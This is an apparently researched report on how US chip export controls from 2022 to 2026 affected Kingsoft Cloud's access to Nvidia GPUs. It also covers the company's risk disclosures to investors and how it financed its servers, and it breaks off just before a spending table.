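# Kingsoft Cloud's GPU supply under US chip export controls

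## The company, the US rules and the chips they cut off

Kingsoft Cloud is a Chinese cloud computing company based in Beijing and listed on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong. Most of its income comes from public cloud, which is computing power, storage and network capacity that customers rent in its data centres. The rest comes from dedicated systems it builds for clients in fields such as government and finance. Its *Form 20-F* for 2025, the annual report that foreign companies listed in the United States file with the securities regulator, reports about 101,500 servers and revenue of RMB9.56 billion ($1.37 billion), up 22.8% in a year. Kingsoft Cloud's largest shareholder is Kingsoft Corporation, a Hong Kong-listed maker of office software and games. The phone and car maker Xiaomi also holds shares. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, chairs Kingsoft Cloud's board, and Kingsoft Cloud works out of Xiaomi's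 science park. In 财新网's *金山软件公布2026年第三季度业绩* (2026), a sponsored page on the Caixin news site, Kingsoft Corporation describes the AI needs of the Xiaomi and Kingsoft businesses as one source of Kingsoft Cloud's growth, alongside outside customers that include AI laboratories and self-driving developers.

AI now drives the company's growth. In the third quarter of 2026 it billed customers RMB1.68 billion for AI computing, 115% more than a year earlier. 凤凰网's *金山云收入创5年最快增速* (2026) puts that at 61% of public cloud revenue, up from 45% in the same quarter of 2025. Those customers either train models or run finished ones, which is called inference, and both jobs need accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. For years that meant graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia, partly because they were fast and partly because so much AI software is written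 for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A customer who rents a server with another chip may have to rewrite code first. Kingsoft Cloud's *GPU Elastic Physical Compute*, a product page, shows that the company was already renting out servers with Nvidia's T4 chip and CUDA preinstalled in 2019. More recent documents give less detail. The product descriptions in the 2025 annual report name the Intel and AMD processors in the company's ordinary servers, but no maker or model for its GPU servers. The US rules limited what Kingsoft Cloud could lawfully buy, and for outsiders they are often the best available guide to what it could have bought in a given year.

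### October 2022: processing power and interconnect together

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. It mostly sets technical thresholds rather than banning chips by name. A chip that exceeds them needs an export licence, which is government permission for a particular sale. In late August 2022, US officials told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences to export its two best accelerators, the A100 and the H100, to China. The general rule followed on 7 October.

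Under that rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score, which BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. Multiplying by bit length puts operations of different lengths on one scale. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). The score is the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations of half the length. The A100 exchanges data with other chips at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions.

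The second condition covered link speed because training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, and slow links leave processors idle. But the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by failing either one. Nvidia chose to slow the link. Its A800, announced in November 2022, kept the A100's processor and its score of 4,992, but had a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second, according to Tencent Cloud's listing for the A800 servers it rents out. In 2023, Nvidia did the same with the much faster H100, cutting its link speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 to make the H800.

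For about a year, a Chinese cloud company could legally buy Nvidia's leading processors with a slower connection between them. The slower connection mattered for the largest training runs, much less for inference on a single server, and hardly at all for a customer who rented one or two chips.

### October 2023: TPP and performance density

BIS closed that route on 17 October 2023 by replacing the interconnect condition with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a manufacturer could stay under any TPP limit by selling smaller chips of the same quality, and the buyer could install more of them.

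*AI 管制前沿* (段, 蒋 and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, sets out the resulting thresholds. A chip falls in the upper tier if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. A chip falls in the lower tier if its TPP is from 2,400 to below 4,800 and its density is from 1.6 to below 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is from 3.2 to below 5.92. Chips in both tiers in principle need a licence.

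The A800's performance score of 4,992 had always been above the rule's first threshold of 4,800, and its slow link no longer exempted it. The H800 scored far higher, at roughly 15,800. The new thresholds were due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the US government told Nvidia to apply them to these chips immediately. Older and smaller products stayed legal. The T4 that Kingsoft Cloud had offered in 2019 scores 65 × 16 = 1,040, below every threshold in the rule, but it is far too weak for training a modern large model.

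Nvidia responded to the rules with the H20, a chip for large AI work. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. The chip measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. That is below the limit of 3.2 that applies because its TPP exceeds 1,600. At a TPP of 2,400, the same density would have put the H20 in the lower tier.

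Because the test no longer counted interconnect speed, Nvidia had no reason to slow the H20's links. They run at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The scores in the table are calculated from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Sale to China without a licence |
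|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Until August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Not since August 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | 2023, until October |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 | Never |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's raw computing power. A Chinese buyer would need six or seven H20s to match one H100 in training, plus extra servers, electricity and floor space. The 2023 rule therefore raised the cost of training in China but had much less effect on inference.

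### December 2024: memory, machines and the Entity List

On 2 December 2024 BIS targeted the industry that might one day replace Nvidia in China. It required licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory beside the processor in advanced accelerators, and for two dozen more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese chip and toolmaking firms, to the Entity List, the US register of organisations that nobody may export controlled goods to without a licence.

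The December rule did not ban the H20, although the chip carries 96 gigabytes of HBM, because the new HBM control applied only to memory stacks sold separately. Once memory is packaged with a processor, the rules treat the whole package as a processor and judge it by TPP and density, and the H20's figures on those measures had not changed. Nvidia kept selling it in China for another four months. The rule affected Kingsoft Cloud only indirectly, through the Chinese accelerator makers that need HBM for their own products.

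In January 2025, before the change of administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. The rule would have changed little for sales to mainland China, since the chips already needed licences there.

### April 2025: why bandwidth replaced processing power

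On 9 April 2025 US officials told Nvidia by letter that exports of the H20, which had been exempt, now required a licence. Five days later they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing on 15 April. According to the filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS did not change the published thresholds for TPP and density. 段 and colleagues cite the episode as proof that the thresholds are hard to predict, because Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the rule and still lost the market.

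The government told Nvidia it was restricting the chips because they might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That explains its interest in interconnect well, since a supercomputer is many chips joined by fast links, but it explains its interest in memory less well. A more likely reason for the interest in memory is how language models produce text.

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read through the model's stored parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so for a single user it can go through the model at most 57 times a second. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second and can do so at most 48 times. Each token also takes about 140 billion operations, which the H20 could perform more than a thousand times a second. Memory speed is therefore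 the limit, and the low TPP that made the H20 legal hardly affects its performance. Processing power matters more when a server handles many users at once, because one reading of the model serves all of them. It also matters more in training and in processing long prompts. Still, for much inference the H20 matched the H100, which the US had been trying to keep out of China.

A slightly lower TPP limit would have blocked the H20 but encouraged a slightly slower successor with the same memory. The bandwidth limit targeted the feature that made the chip worth buying. It also hurt the kind of business Kingsoft Cloud was building, since Kingsoft Corporation says its cloud associate does high-volume inference, as well as training, for major customers.

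### The H20 returns, the H200 follows, and Beijing objects

The US continued to require licences for H20 sales, but it refused to grant them for only about three months. In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to approve its applications. The government issued the first licences in August, under an arrangement in which it expected to receive 15% of the revenue.

By then the resistance was coming from the Chinese side. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the H20, including the possibility that it could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Over the next few weeks, the press reported that officials were discouraging companies from ordering the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator reportedly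 told large technology firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. None of this was published as a ban, so its reach is hard to establish. Nvidia's H20 sales, which give some idea of it, fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, when it had export licences. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition for the missing orders.

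In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS changed its policy to match. The H200 has the H100's processor with more and faster memory, and its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. BIS kept that threshold but said it would review applications case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation is not. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the US and keep the volume they sold to China below half of what they sold to American customers. The US government also took a 25% charge, which 黃 (2026), in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了*, describes as tariff revenue.

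Chinese policy on the H200 wavered. In January 2026, the press reported that customs officers were turning the chip away and, later that month, that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies. Some orders did go through despite the official discouragement. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November 2026 that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers all Chinese buyers and does not show whether Kingsoft Cloud was among them.

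In the same call, Kress said that the shipments had stopped. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter. The January licensing policy remained in place, but Nvidia was no longer willing to use it. This change came days after Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the policy, resigned amid scrutiny of his personal ties to a Chinese executive.

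### November 2026: renting chips abroad

Until that month, Chinese companies could still rent chips they could not import. Export controls had developed around the movement of goods, and 段 and colleagues explain that under BIS's own earlier opinions, supplying computing power over a network did not normally count as an export. BIS warned in May 2025 that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial use was still allowed. In August 2026, *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) still described renting Nvidia hardware in Thailand or Malaysia as perfectly legal, while BIS staff drew up a list of the countries where Chinese firms did so.

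The new rule appeared on 16 November and took effect on the 19th. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre to get a licence if they know the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. It separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to a US company. It also repeals the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule.

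Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 chips, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. A Chinese start-up that rents a few dozen GPUs abroad to serve an app would not reach it by itself, but a company training a large model would pass it quickly.

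The rule also covers data centres that already supplied Chinese customers above the threshold. Those that want to continue have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

Chinese companies reacted within days. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, abandoned a plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected delays in training the company's next models, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), while the Chinese government called the rule "economic coercion".

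The rule covers Kingsoft Cloud as a customer because the company is headquartered in Beijing, even though its parent is registered in the Cayman Islands. Renting foreign capacity and passing it on to Chinese clients under another name would not avoid the rule, which covers indirect as well as direct access. Read literally, the rule may also cover the company as a supplier, through its own data centres in China, because it applies to data centres "wherever located" and sets a 90-day deadline for any that already provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. However, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, presents the measure as aimed at data centres in third countries.

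## What Kingsoft Cloud tells investors about chip supply

US securities rules require listed companies to warn investors about what could harm their business, in passages called risk factors. Kingsoft Cloud revises its risk factors each spring for its annual report, Form 20-F. Over four years, its warnings about chips have become more direct. In late 2022, it discussed US restrictions on its customers but not the new limits on what it could buy. By April 2026, it was warning that US controls might keep it from getting the hardware it needs, though it named no chip and did not say whether it had ever run short.

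### From restricted customers to restricted chips

Kingsoft Cloud listed its shares in Hong Kong in December 2022, less than three months after the first US chip rule. It told investors at the time that some of its customers were on the Entity List. These customers mostly bought cloud services, server hosting, maintenance and management software, and brought in less than 1% of its revenue. Its legal adviser had concluded that the immediate and direct effect of US restrictions would not be material, because the company passed no US-controlled products or technology to those customers, it was not on the list itself, and the sums were negligible.

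All of this concerns Kingsoft Cloud's role as a seller, not its ability to buy accelerators. The company did not mention the October rule in that discussion, although the US had already cut off the A100 and H100. It may have seen little urgency because Nvidia had announced the A800 in November.

Kingsoft Cloud filed its annual report for 2022 on 27 April 2023 and released it in Hong Kong as *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2023). The report kept the conclusion that the impact would not be material, but now presented it as the company's own belief and no longer cited the legal adviser. It also cut the passage so heavily that it refers to "such customers" without explaining who they are. The sanctions passage still did not mention the chip rule, by then six months old, so "not material" was not a judgement on chip supply. The rule may not have hurt the company much yet, because Chinese companies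 could still buy the A800 and H800.

Kingsoft Cloud (2024) filed its next report on 30 April 2024, six months after the US had stopped sales of the A800 and H800. The company dropped the remark about its customers and the belief that the impact would not be material. It added a paragraph on BIS rules meant to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, including some for AI training. It also warned that tighter controls could further restrict its ability to source semiconductors "directly or indirectly". The word "indirectly" matters because a cloud company that buys complete servers depends on what the server maker can obtain.

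Kingsoft Cloud described the rules in this paragraph as effective on 4 April 2024, but the rule that BIS brought into force on that date mostly corrected and clarified the controls of October 2023. A reader could not tell from the paragraph that the best Nvidia chips a Chinese buyer could lawfully import had changed six months earlier.

### A separate warning about hardware

Kingsoft Cloud (2026) filed its report for 2025 on 23 April 2026. The report now has a risk factor on hardware supply, separate from the one on sanctions. The company warns that its business depends on "the stable and timely supply of hardware", and that US controls on advanced semiconductors "may limit our ability to source necessary hardware" for research or infrastructure.

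The company also says that export controls, political tension or a worldwide supply problem could cause shortages, delays or sharp price rises. If it then could not get enough hardware on reasonable terms, it might fail to meet customer demand. Its service would suffer, it would lose customers and its costs would rise.

Other parts of the same report help explain why a delay could be expensive. The company commits to data-centre costs and equipment purchases in advance, based on expected demand. Its data-centre costs came to RMB3.13 billion in 2025. If accelerators arrive late, it may be paying for space and network capacity that earn nothing. It could also lose business from its fairly large customers, those that each spend more than RMB700,000 a year, which provided 98.3% of its revenue in 2025. The company warns that some customers may also use competitors' clouds, and those customers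 could move their work to a rival that has the chips.

The company also changed its warning about infrastructure spending. In its 2023 report, it warned about spending on data centres and research, and said new technology might make its own technologies obsolete. In the 2025 report, it added servers, storage and networking equipment, and warned that existing hardware could become obsolete. The company now warns both that it may fail to get advanced servers and that any it buys may lose their value before it has earned back the cost.

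The separate hardware warning probably first appeared in the report for 2024 or the report for 2025. The 2025 report places it between infrastructure spending and the company's history of negative cash flow, but the 2022 and 2023 reports have nothing between those two topics. If the company wrote the warning for the 2024 report, it did so while Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China without a licence, possibly only days before that ended. If it wrote the warning for the 2025 report, it had already seen the US block H20 sales and then allow them again, and Chinese officials discourage companies from buying the chip.

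Kingsoft Cloud (2025) filed its 2024 annual report on 15 April 2025, the day Nvidia disclosed the H20 licence requirement and six days after Nvidia learned of it. That would have left almost no time to update a long annual report, so the report is unlikely to show how Kingsoft Cloud reacted to the requirement.

Kingsoft Cloud's sanctions passage became vaguer, even though its hardware warning is now more specific. In the 2025 version, the company no longer cites the April 2024 rule or mentions chips for AI training, and refers in general terms to growing restrictions on advanced computing chips, supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing. It does not mention the H20 licence requirement or the newer policy on the H200 in this passage.

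Kingsoft Cloud describes some ways in which controls could hurt it without stopping a shipment. US and Chinese companies can end contracts with each other if either government prohibits the work. An investigation could damage the company's reputation even if the fine were small, and so could press reports about violations by unrelated companies. The company also warns that long-lasting restrictions on Chinese firms on the Entity List could harm the whole industry. This is a realistic concern for server buyers, because in March 2025 BIS added several subsidiaries of Inspur, China's largest server maker, to the list.

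### What the company leaves out about its suppliers

In the passages on hardware and sanctions in its 2022, 2023 and 2025 reports, Kingsoft Cloud does not name Nvidia or Huawei, the best-known Chinese maker of accelerators. Nor does it mention the A800, H800, H20 or Huawei's Ascend chips. It gives no figures for chips in stock, chips on order or delivery times, and does not say how much of its hardware depends on US technology.

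Kingsoft Cloud has been much more specific about its customers than about its suppliers. When it listed in Hong Kong, it disclosed that its five largest customers had provided 50.9% of revenue in the first half of 2022, and that Xiaomi alone had provided 11.4%. In its risk factors, the company says that it relies on telecommunications operators for bandwidth and on outside providers for some servers and racks, and that some of the bandwidth contracts commit it to minimum purchases.

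The highlights of Kingsoft Cloud's *2024 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* say that the company reviewed 43 suppliers on site and that all its suppliers complied with its rules, but they do not name the suppliers. Hong Kong's listing rules call for companies to disclose the share of purchases that comes from their largest suppliers, but do not require names. Even a supplier's name might reveal little about the chips inside its servers, because a server maker can fit the same model with accelerators from different companies.

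### How far a risk factor counts as evidence

The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives a company some protection from shareholder lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong, if the company accompanied the forecast with meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Kingsoft Cloud invokes this "safe harbor" in its results announcement of March 2025. A missing warning could weaken a company's defence in court, while an unnecessary one does it little harm, so companies have good reason to warn about nearly everything. A careful lawyer would therefore write that US controls "may limit" supply whether or not Kingsoft Cloud was having trouble getting chips.

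US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as a mere possibility when it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue such a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had repeated its usual warnings after finding a security flaw. If Kingsoft Cloud had suffered a serious shortage by April 2026, writing only "may limit" would have carried some legal risk. This is weak evidence against a severe shortage, but the company could have had smaller ones that it considered immaterial. It might also have avoided a shortage by paying more or accepting weaker chips.

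Kingsoft Cloud's omissions are even harder to interpret. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that shareholders cannot sue over a pure omission under the main part of the anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. They have to show that the omission made something else the company said misleading. Kingsoft Cloud can therefore leave out its chip suppliers at little legal risk. It also has commercial reasons to do so, since a list of chips and quantities would help competitors and US officials would read it. If the company doesn't mention Nvidia or Huawei, that does not show that it lacks Nvidia chips or avoids Chinese ones.

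Changes in the text are better evidence than the text itself because someone chose to make them. Dropping "not material" in April 2024 suggests that the company, or its lawyers, no longer wanted to make that claim. The separate hardware warning suggests that supply had become a larger concern. But that concern could have grown even if hardware was no harder to get. Kingsoft Cloud's capital expenditure more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and with more spent on servers, a late delivery would do the company more harm.

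Kingsoft Cloud updates these warnings yearly, so they also lag behind events. The return of the H20 and the opening to the H200 both came between the annual reports of April 2025 and April 2026. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad came after the latest annual report. The next report is due by the end of April 2027, more than two months after BIS's deadline for existing data centres to obtain licences.

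### Access to American investors

Kingsoft Cloud also needs money to buy chips, and separate US rules on investment in Chinese technology could affect where it gets that money. In October 2024 the US Treasury issued a rule, effective 2 January 2025, that bars US investors from making certain investments in a "Covered Foreign Person" and requires them to report others. The term covers businesses tied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that do specified work in semiconductors, quantum technology or AI.

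Kingsoft Cloud believes that it is not a Covered Foreign Person. It gives no reasons in the risk factor, but the most likely one is that the rule focuses on companies that develop AI systems or that design and make chips, whereas Kingsoft Cloud mainly rents out computing power. But the rule also covers companies that install supercomputers above a certain performance, and a large enough cluster of accelerators might count as one. The company acknowledges that a change in its business or in the law could alter its status.

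Kingsoft Cloud's account of the law also appears to be out of date. The annual report describes the position "as of the date of this prospectus supplement", a phrase used in documents for selling shares. The company probably copied the wording from a share sale it launched on 16 April 2025, the day after it filed its 2024 annual report, when its *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2025) offered 18.5 million American depositary shares. If so, the wording was a year old when the company filed it again. The passage does not mention that in December 2025 Congress wrote the investment programme into law and added high-performance computing to the fields it covers.

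Being reclassified would hurt the company because it cannot yet fund its expansion from its own income. In 2025 it lost RMB943.7 million, and its operating cash flow fell about RMB1.2 billion short of its capital expenditure. It covers the gap with bank loans, loans from related companies, leases and share sales. The April 2025 share sale and a private placement alongside it totaled $292 million, according to *Kingsoft Cloud HK$2.8 billion placement of shares*, a page by Davis Polk, a law firm that advised the company. Davis Polk also advised on the HK$2.8 billion Hong Kong placement, which relied on a US exemption for sales made outside the country.

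The Treasury rule applies to American investors wherever they buy, so selling shares in Hong Kong would not by itself avoid it. The rule exempts publicly traded securities, so Americans could probably keep trading the company's existing shares. Private deals would be more likely to fall under the rule. In a February 2025 memorandum, the White House also raised the possibility of restricting investment in publicly traded securities. The company expects that reclassification would significantly reduce its ability to raise capital and could push down its share price. At a lower price, it would have to issue more shares to pay for the same number of servers.

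Some of Kingsoft Cloud's funding doesn't depend on American investors. Kingsoft Corporation agreed to buy a fifth of the shares on offer in April 2025, counting its own placement, and Xiaomi has lent the company money. Losing American investors would make Kingsoft Cloud more dependent on those two shareholders, and on banks and leasing companies.

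## How it bought, leased and financed servers as the rules changed

Kingsoft Cloud buys some of its servers, leases others and runs some services on machines that belong to other companies. It does not publish how much of its AI capacity comes from each source. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists its main suppliers as data-centre operators, telecommunications operators, server providers and sellers of network parts in China. The company therefore probably gets most of its accelerators already built into servers, with at least one Chinese seller between it and the chipmaker.

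### Who carries the risk of scarce chips

When Kingsoft Cloud buys a server outright, it carries most of the risk itself. If a rule changes between order and delivery, the seller may be unable to deliver, and Kingsoft Cloud bears the cost of the delay. Once the server is running, a new export rule is much less of a threat, because US rules have restricted new sales but have not required buyers to give up chips they already had. The main risk then is that the server loses value. In 2024 the company wrote off RMB919.7 million of its public cloud equipment and other long-lived assets because it no longer expected them to earn back their book value.

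A finance lease works much like buying on credit. A leasing company pays for the server, and Kingsoft Cloud uses it and pays in instalments. Both the server and the debt appear on Kingsoft Cloud's balance sheet, and it generally has to keep paying even if a better chip makes the server hard to rent out. Who bears the loss if the server never arrives depends on the contract, which Kingsoft Cloud does not publish. In a sale-and-leaseback, Kingsoft Cloud sells equipment it already has and rents it back, which raises cash without adding chips.

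When Kingsoft Cloud uses machines that belong to someone else, the owner has to find the chips and Kingsoft Cloud has less money at stake. But if machines are scarce, the owner can raise the price at renewal or pick another tenant. A manager said on the August 2026 results call that the company now had some projects in which it manages equipment without owning it. According to Benzinga's *Kingsoft Cloud Hldgs Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a machine-made transcript, management also said that a provider needs its own computing power to make good money from selling access to finished AI models. That gives the company a reason to keep buying even when hardware is scarce.

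Customers take on some of the risk too. Management said the company usually rents out computing power on long contracts, under which customers pay for the full capacity whether or not they use it. These contracts protect Kingsoft Cloud if servers sit idle, but not if they arrive late.

Kingsoft Cloud seems to have moved from leasing towards buying. In the first half of 2025 it added RMB4.95 billion of equipment, including leases, but used only RMB1.38 billion in cash for investing activities. In the first half of 2026 it added RMB6.24 billion and used RMB4.54 billion. The difference, which roughly indicates how much equipment it leased or financed, fell from about RMB3.6 billion to RMB1.7 billion. The estimate is rough because investing cash flow includes other items. Share sales in April and October 2025 partly explain the shift, because they gave the company more cash to spend.

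### Loans and leases from Kingsoft Corporation and Xiaomi

On 4 December 2023, seven weeks after BIS published the rule that cut off the A800 and H800, Kingsoft Corporation agreed to lend Kingsoft Cloud up to RMB1.5 billion. Kingsoft Cloud's *2025 Annual Report* gives the loan's purpose as buying computing equipment and funding research and development. Demand for AI computing was rising fast that year and would have been reason enough to borrow, so the timing alone doesn't show that the rule prompted the loan.

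Kingsoft Cloud could draw the first RMB500 million of the facility without security. To draw more, it had to give its parent a claim on some of its fixed assets. It drew nothing on the secured part in 2025, and the facility ended on 31 December that year.

Xiaomi's support takes more forms. Under an agreement that runs from 2025 to 2027, it can provide finance leases, secured loans and factoring, which means paying Kingsoft Cloud early for invoices that customers have yet to settle. The agreement caps each at a maximum outstanding balance. For 2025 the figures were:

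| Xiaomi financing | Ceiling (RMB million) | Used in 2025 (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance leases, including sale-and-leaseback | 1,200 | 883.0 |
| Factoring | 1,200 | 150.9 |
| Secured loans | 2,000 | 0 |

The leases relate most directly to chip supply because the agreement allows both sale-and-leasebacks and direct leases, in which Xiaomi could pay for new servers. Kingsoft Cloud does not say how the RMB883 million divides between the two types of lease. Xiaomi also sells hardware to Kingsoft Cloud under a separate agreement, which covers switches and other network devices. Those sales came to only RMB29.6 million in the last five months of 2025, far too little for a large accelerator purchase.

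Xiaomi is also a major customer, paying RMB2.26 billion for cloud services in 2025. That was 24% of Kingsoft Cloud's revenue and almost the full amount the agreement allowed. In June 2026 shareholders raised the combined limit for 2026 and 2027 by 39%, to RMB10 billion. Xiaomi's large orders make it safer for Kingsoft Cloud to buy servers in advance, but they also mean that Kingsoft Cloud could lose a major customer and a lender at the same time if Xiaomi runs into trouble.

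At the end of 2025 the company had pledged equipment and receivables with a book value of RMB2.77 billion to banks and other lenders as security for RMB2.84 billion of borrowing. Of that borrowing, 61% was due after more than a year, compared with 34% a year earlier. Longer loans suit servers that earn their cost back over several years. The two share sales contributed more than the loans to the rise in the company's cash, from RMB2.65 billion to RMB6.02 billion during 2025.

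This money lets the company order quickly when a seller has stock, which is useful because Nvidia's chips have gone on and off sale within months. It does not let the company bypass export rules.

### What managers have said about supply

Kingsoft Cloud gave its fullest account of how it copes with limited chip supply on its August 2026 call, when an analyst asked how procurement had gone since June. A senior vice president replied that the market had been hearing about limited supply since 2023 and that this was "a new norm". He said the constraints had not held back China's AI industry much, and that Kingsoft Cloud was dealing with them by working with more partners and suppliers and making its systems compatible with more Chinese chips. The company's purchases were large and infrequent, he said, so monthly figures varied widely.

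He admitted that supply was difficult but gave no chip model, quantity or delivery time. The chief financial officer, Li Yi, kept the base case for 2026 capital expenditure at RMB15 billion, including leases. If the company had expected to be unable to get servers, it would have had reason to lower that figure, although it could also have planned to spend the money on more expensive or less capable ones.

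Li had been a little more direct earlier in the year. In its first-quarter results, Kingsoft Cloud (2026) quotes her as saying that adjusted gross profit grew 7.2% "despite overall supply chain challenges". Revenue had grown much faster, by 37.2%. The phrase could equally refer to export controls or to the price of memory and other parts, which had risen worldwide.

Kingsoft Cloud held its next earnings call on 24 November 2026, eight days after BIS published its rule on renting chips abroad and a week after Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping to China. According to ITBear's bilingual transcript, *金山云 Kingsoft Cloud Holdings Limited 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026), the chief executive, Zou Tao, opened by saying that the interplay of technology, supply and demand, and regulation had become "more complex". He said short-term fluctuations did not change the industry's long-term potential,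 and did not mention Nvidia or the new rule in that passage.

### Whether the company stockpiled

At least for the period discussed on the August 2026 call, the idea that Kingsoft Cloud stockpiled Nvidia chips is an inference from its accounts. Chinese technology companies had an obvious reason to buy the chips before each deadline, but Kingsoft Cloud did not describe its spending that way on the call. Neither management nor the analysts used the word "stockpiling", and when asked about procurement, management talked about finding more suppliers and did not mention reserves.

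Kingsoft Cloud's remark in May 2025 about front-loaded investment in computing resources is weak evidence that it was stockpiling servers ahead of US restrictions. Any cloud company has to pay for servers, and may have to start depreciating them, before it can bill customers for them. The remark also concerned the quarter that ended on 31 March, nine days before US officials told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. The company may have expected that restriction, but its investment that quarter cannot have been a response to it. Customers also seem to have taken up the new capacity quickly, as AI gross billing rose from RMB525 million in that quarter to about RMB729 million in the next, so the company was not simply keeping the machines in reserve.

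The third quarter of 2026 looks more like buying ahead. Property and equipment grew by 51% in three months, from RMB13.7 billion to RMB20.7 billion, while AI billing grew by 27%. Stockpiling servers before a ban would produce figures like these, but so would taking delivery of a large cluster in September for a customer who would start paying in October. Management had warned that its purchases came in large batches.

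The quarter also overlapped with the one in which Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China. Some of Kingsoft Cloud's cash capital expenditure of RMB6.2 billion (about $910 million) could have gone on H200s, but much of it probably went on other parts of the servers, network equipment or other chips. Spending it all on the licensed Hopper chips would have meant buying more than a third of Nvidia's total, which is unlikely in a market that includes much larger buyers such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

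### The July 2025 meeting between Jensen Huang and Lei Jun

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Lei Jun in Beijing in mid-July 2025, as Nvidia announced that it expected to resume H20 sales. Chinese media circulated a photograph of the two. Lei was chairman of Kingsoft Cloud until Zou replaced him in March 2026, so the meeting could look like a sign of privileged access to chips.

Lei had a simpler reason for the meeting, since he also runs Xiaomi, which uses Nvidia processors in its cars. The coverage did not report an order or a promise of chips for Kingsoft Cloud. The meeting shows that Lei could talk to Nvidia at the highest level, which may have been useful, but it is not evidence that Kingsoft Cloud received any chips.

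### Spending and billing across the rule changes

The table shows the company's spending alongside the rules, in millions of renminbi. The depreciation figures include amortisation, which spreads the cost of assets such as software over time. They cover only the depreciation and amortisation that the company counts in its cost of revenue, and they include leased servers in every period.

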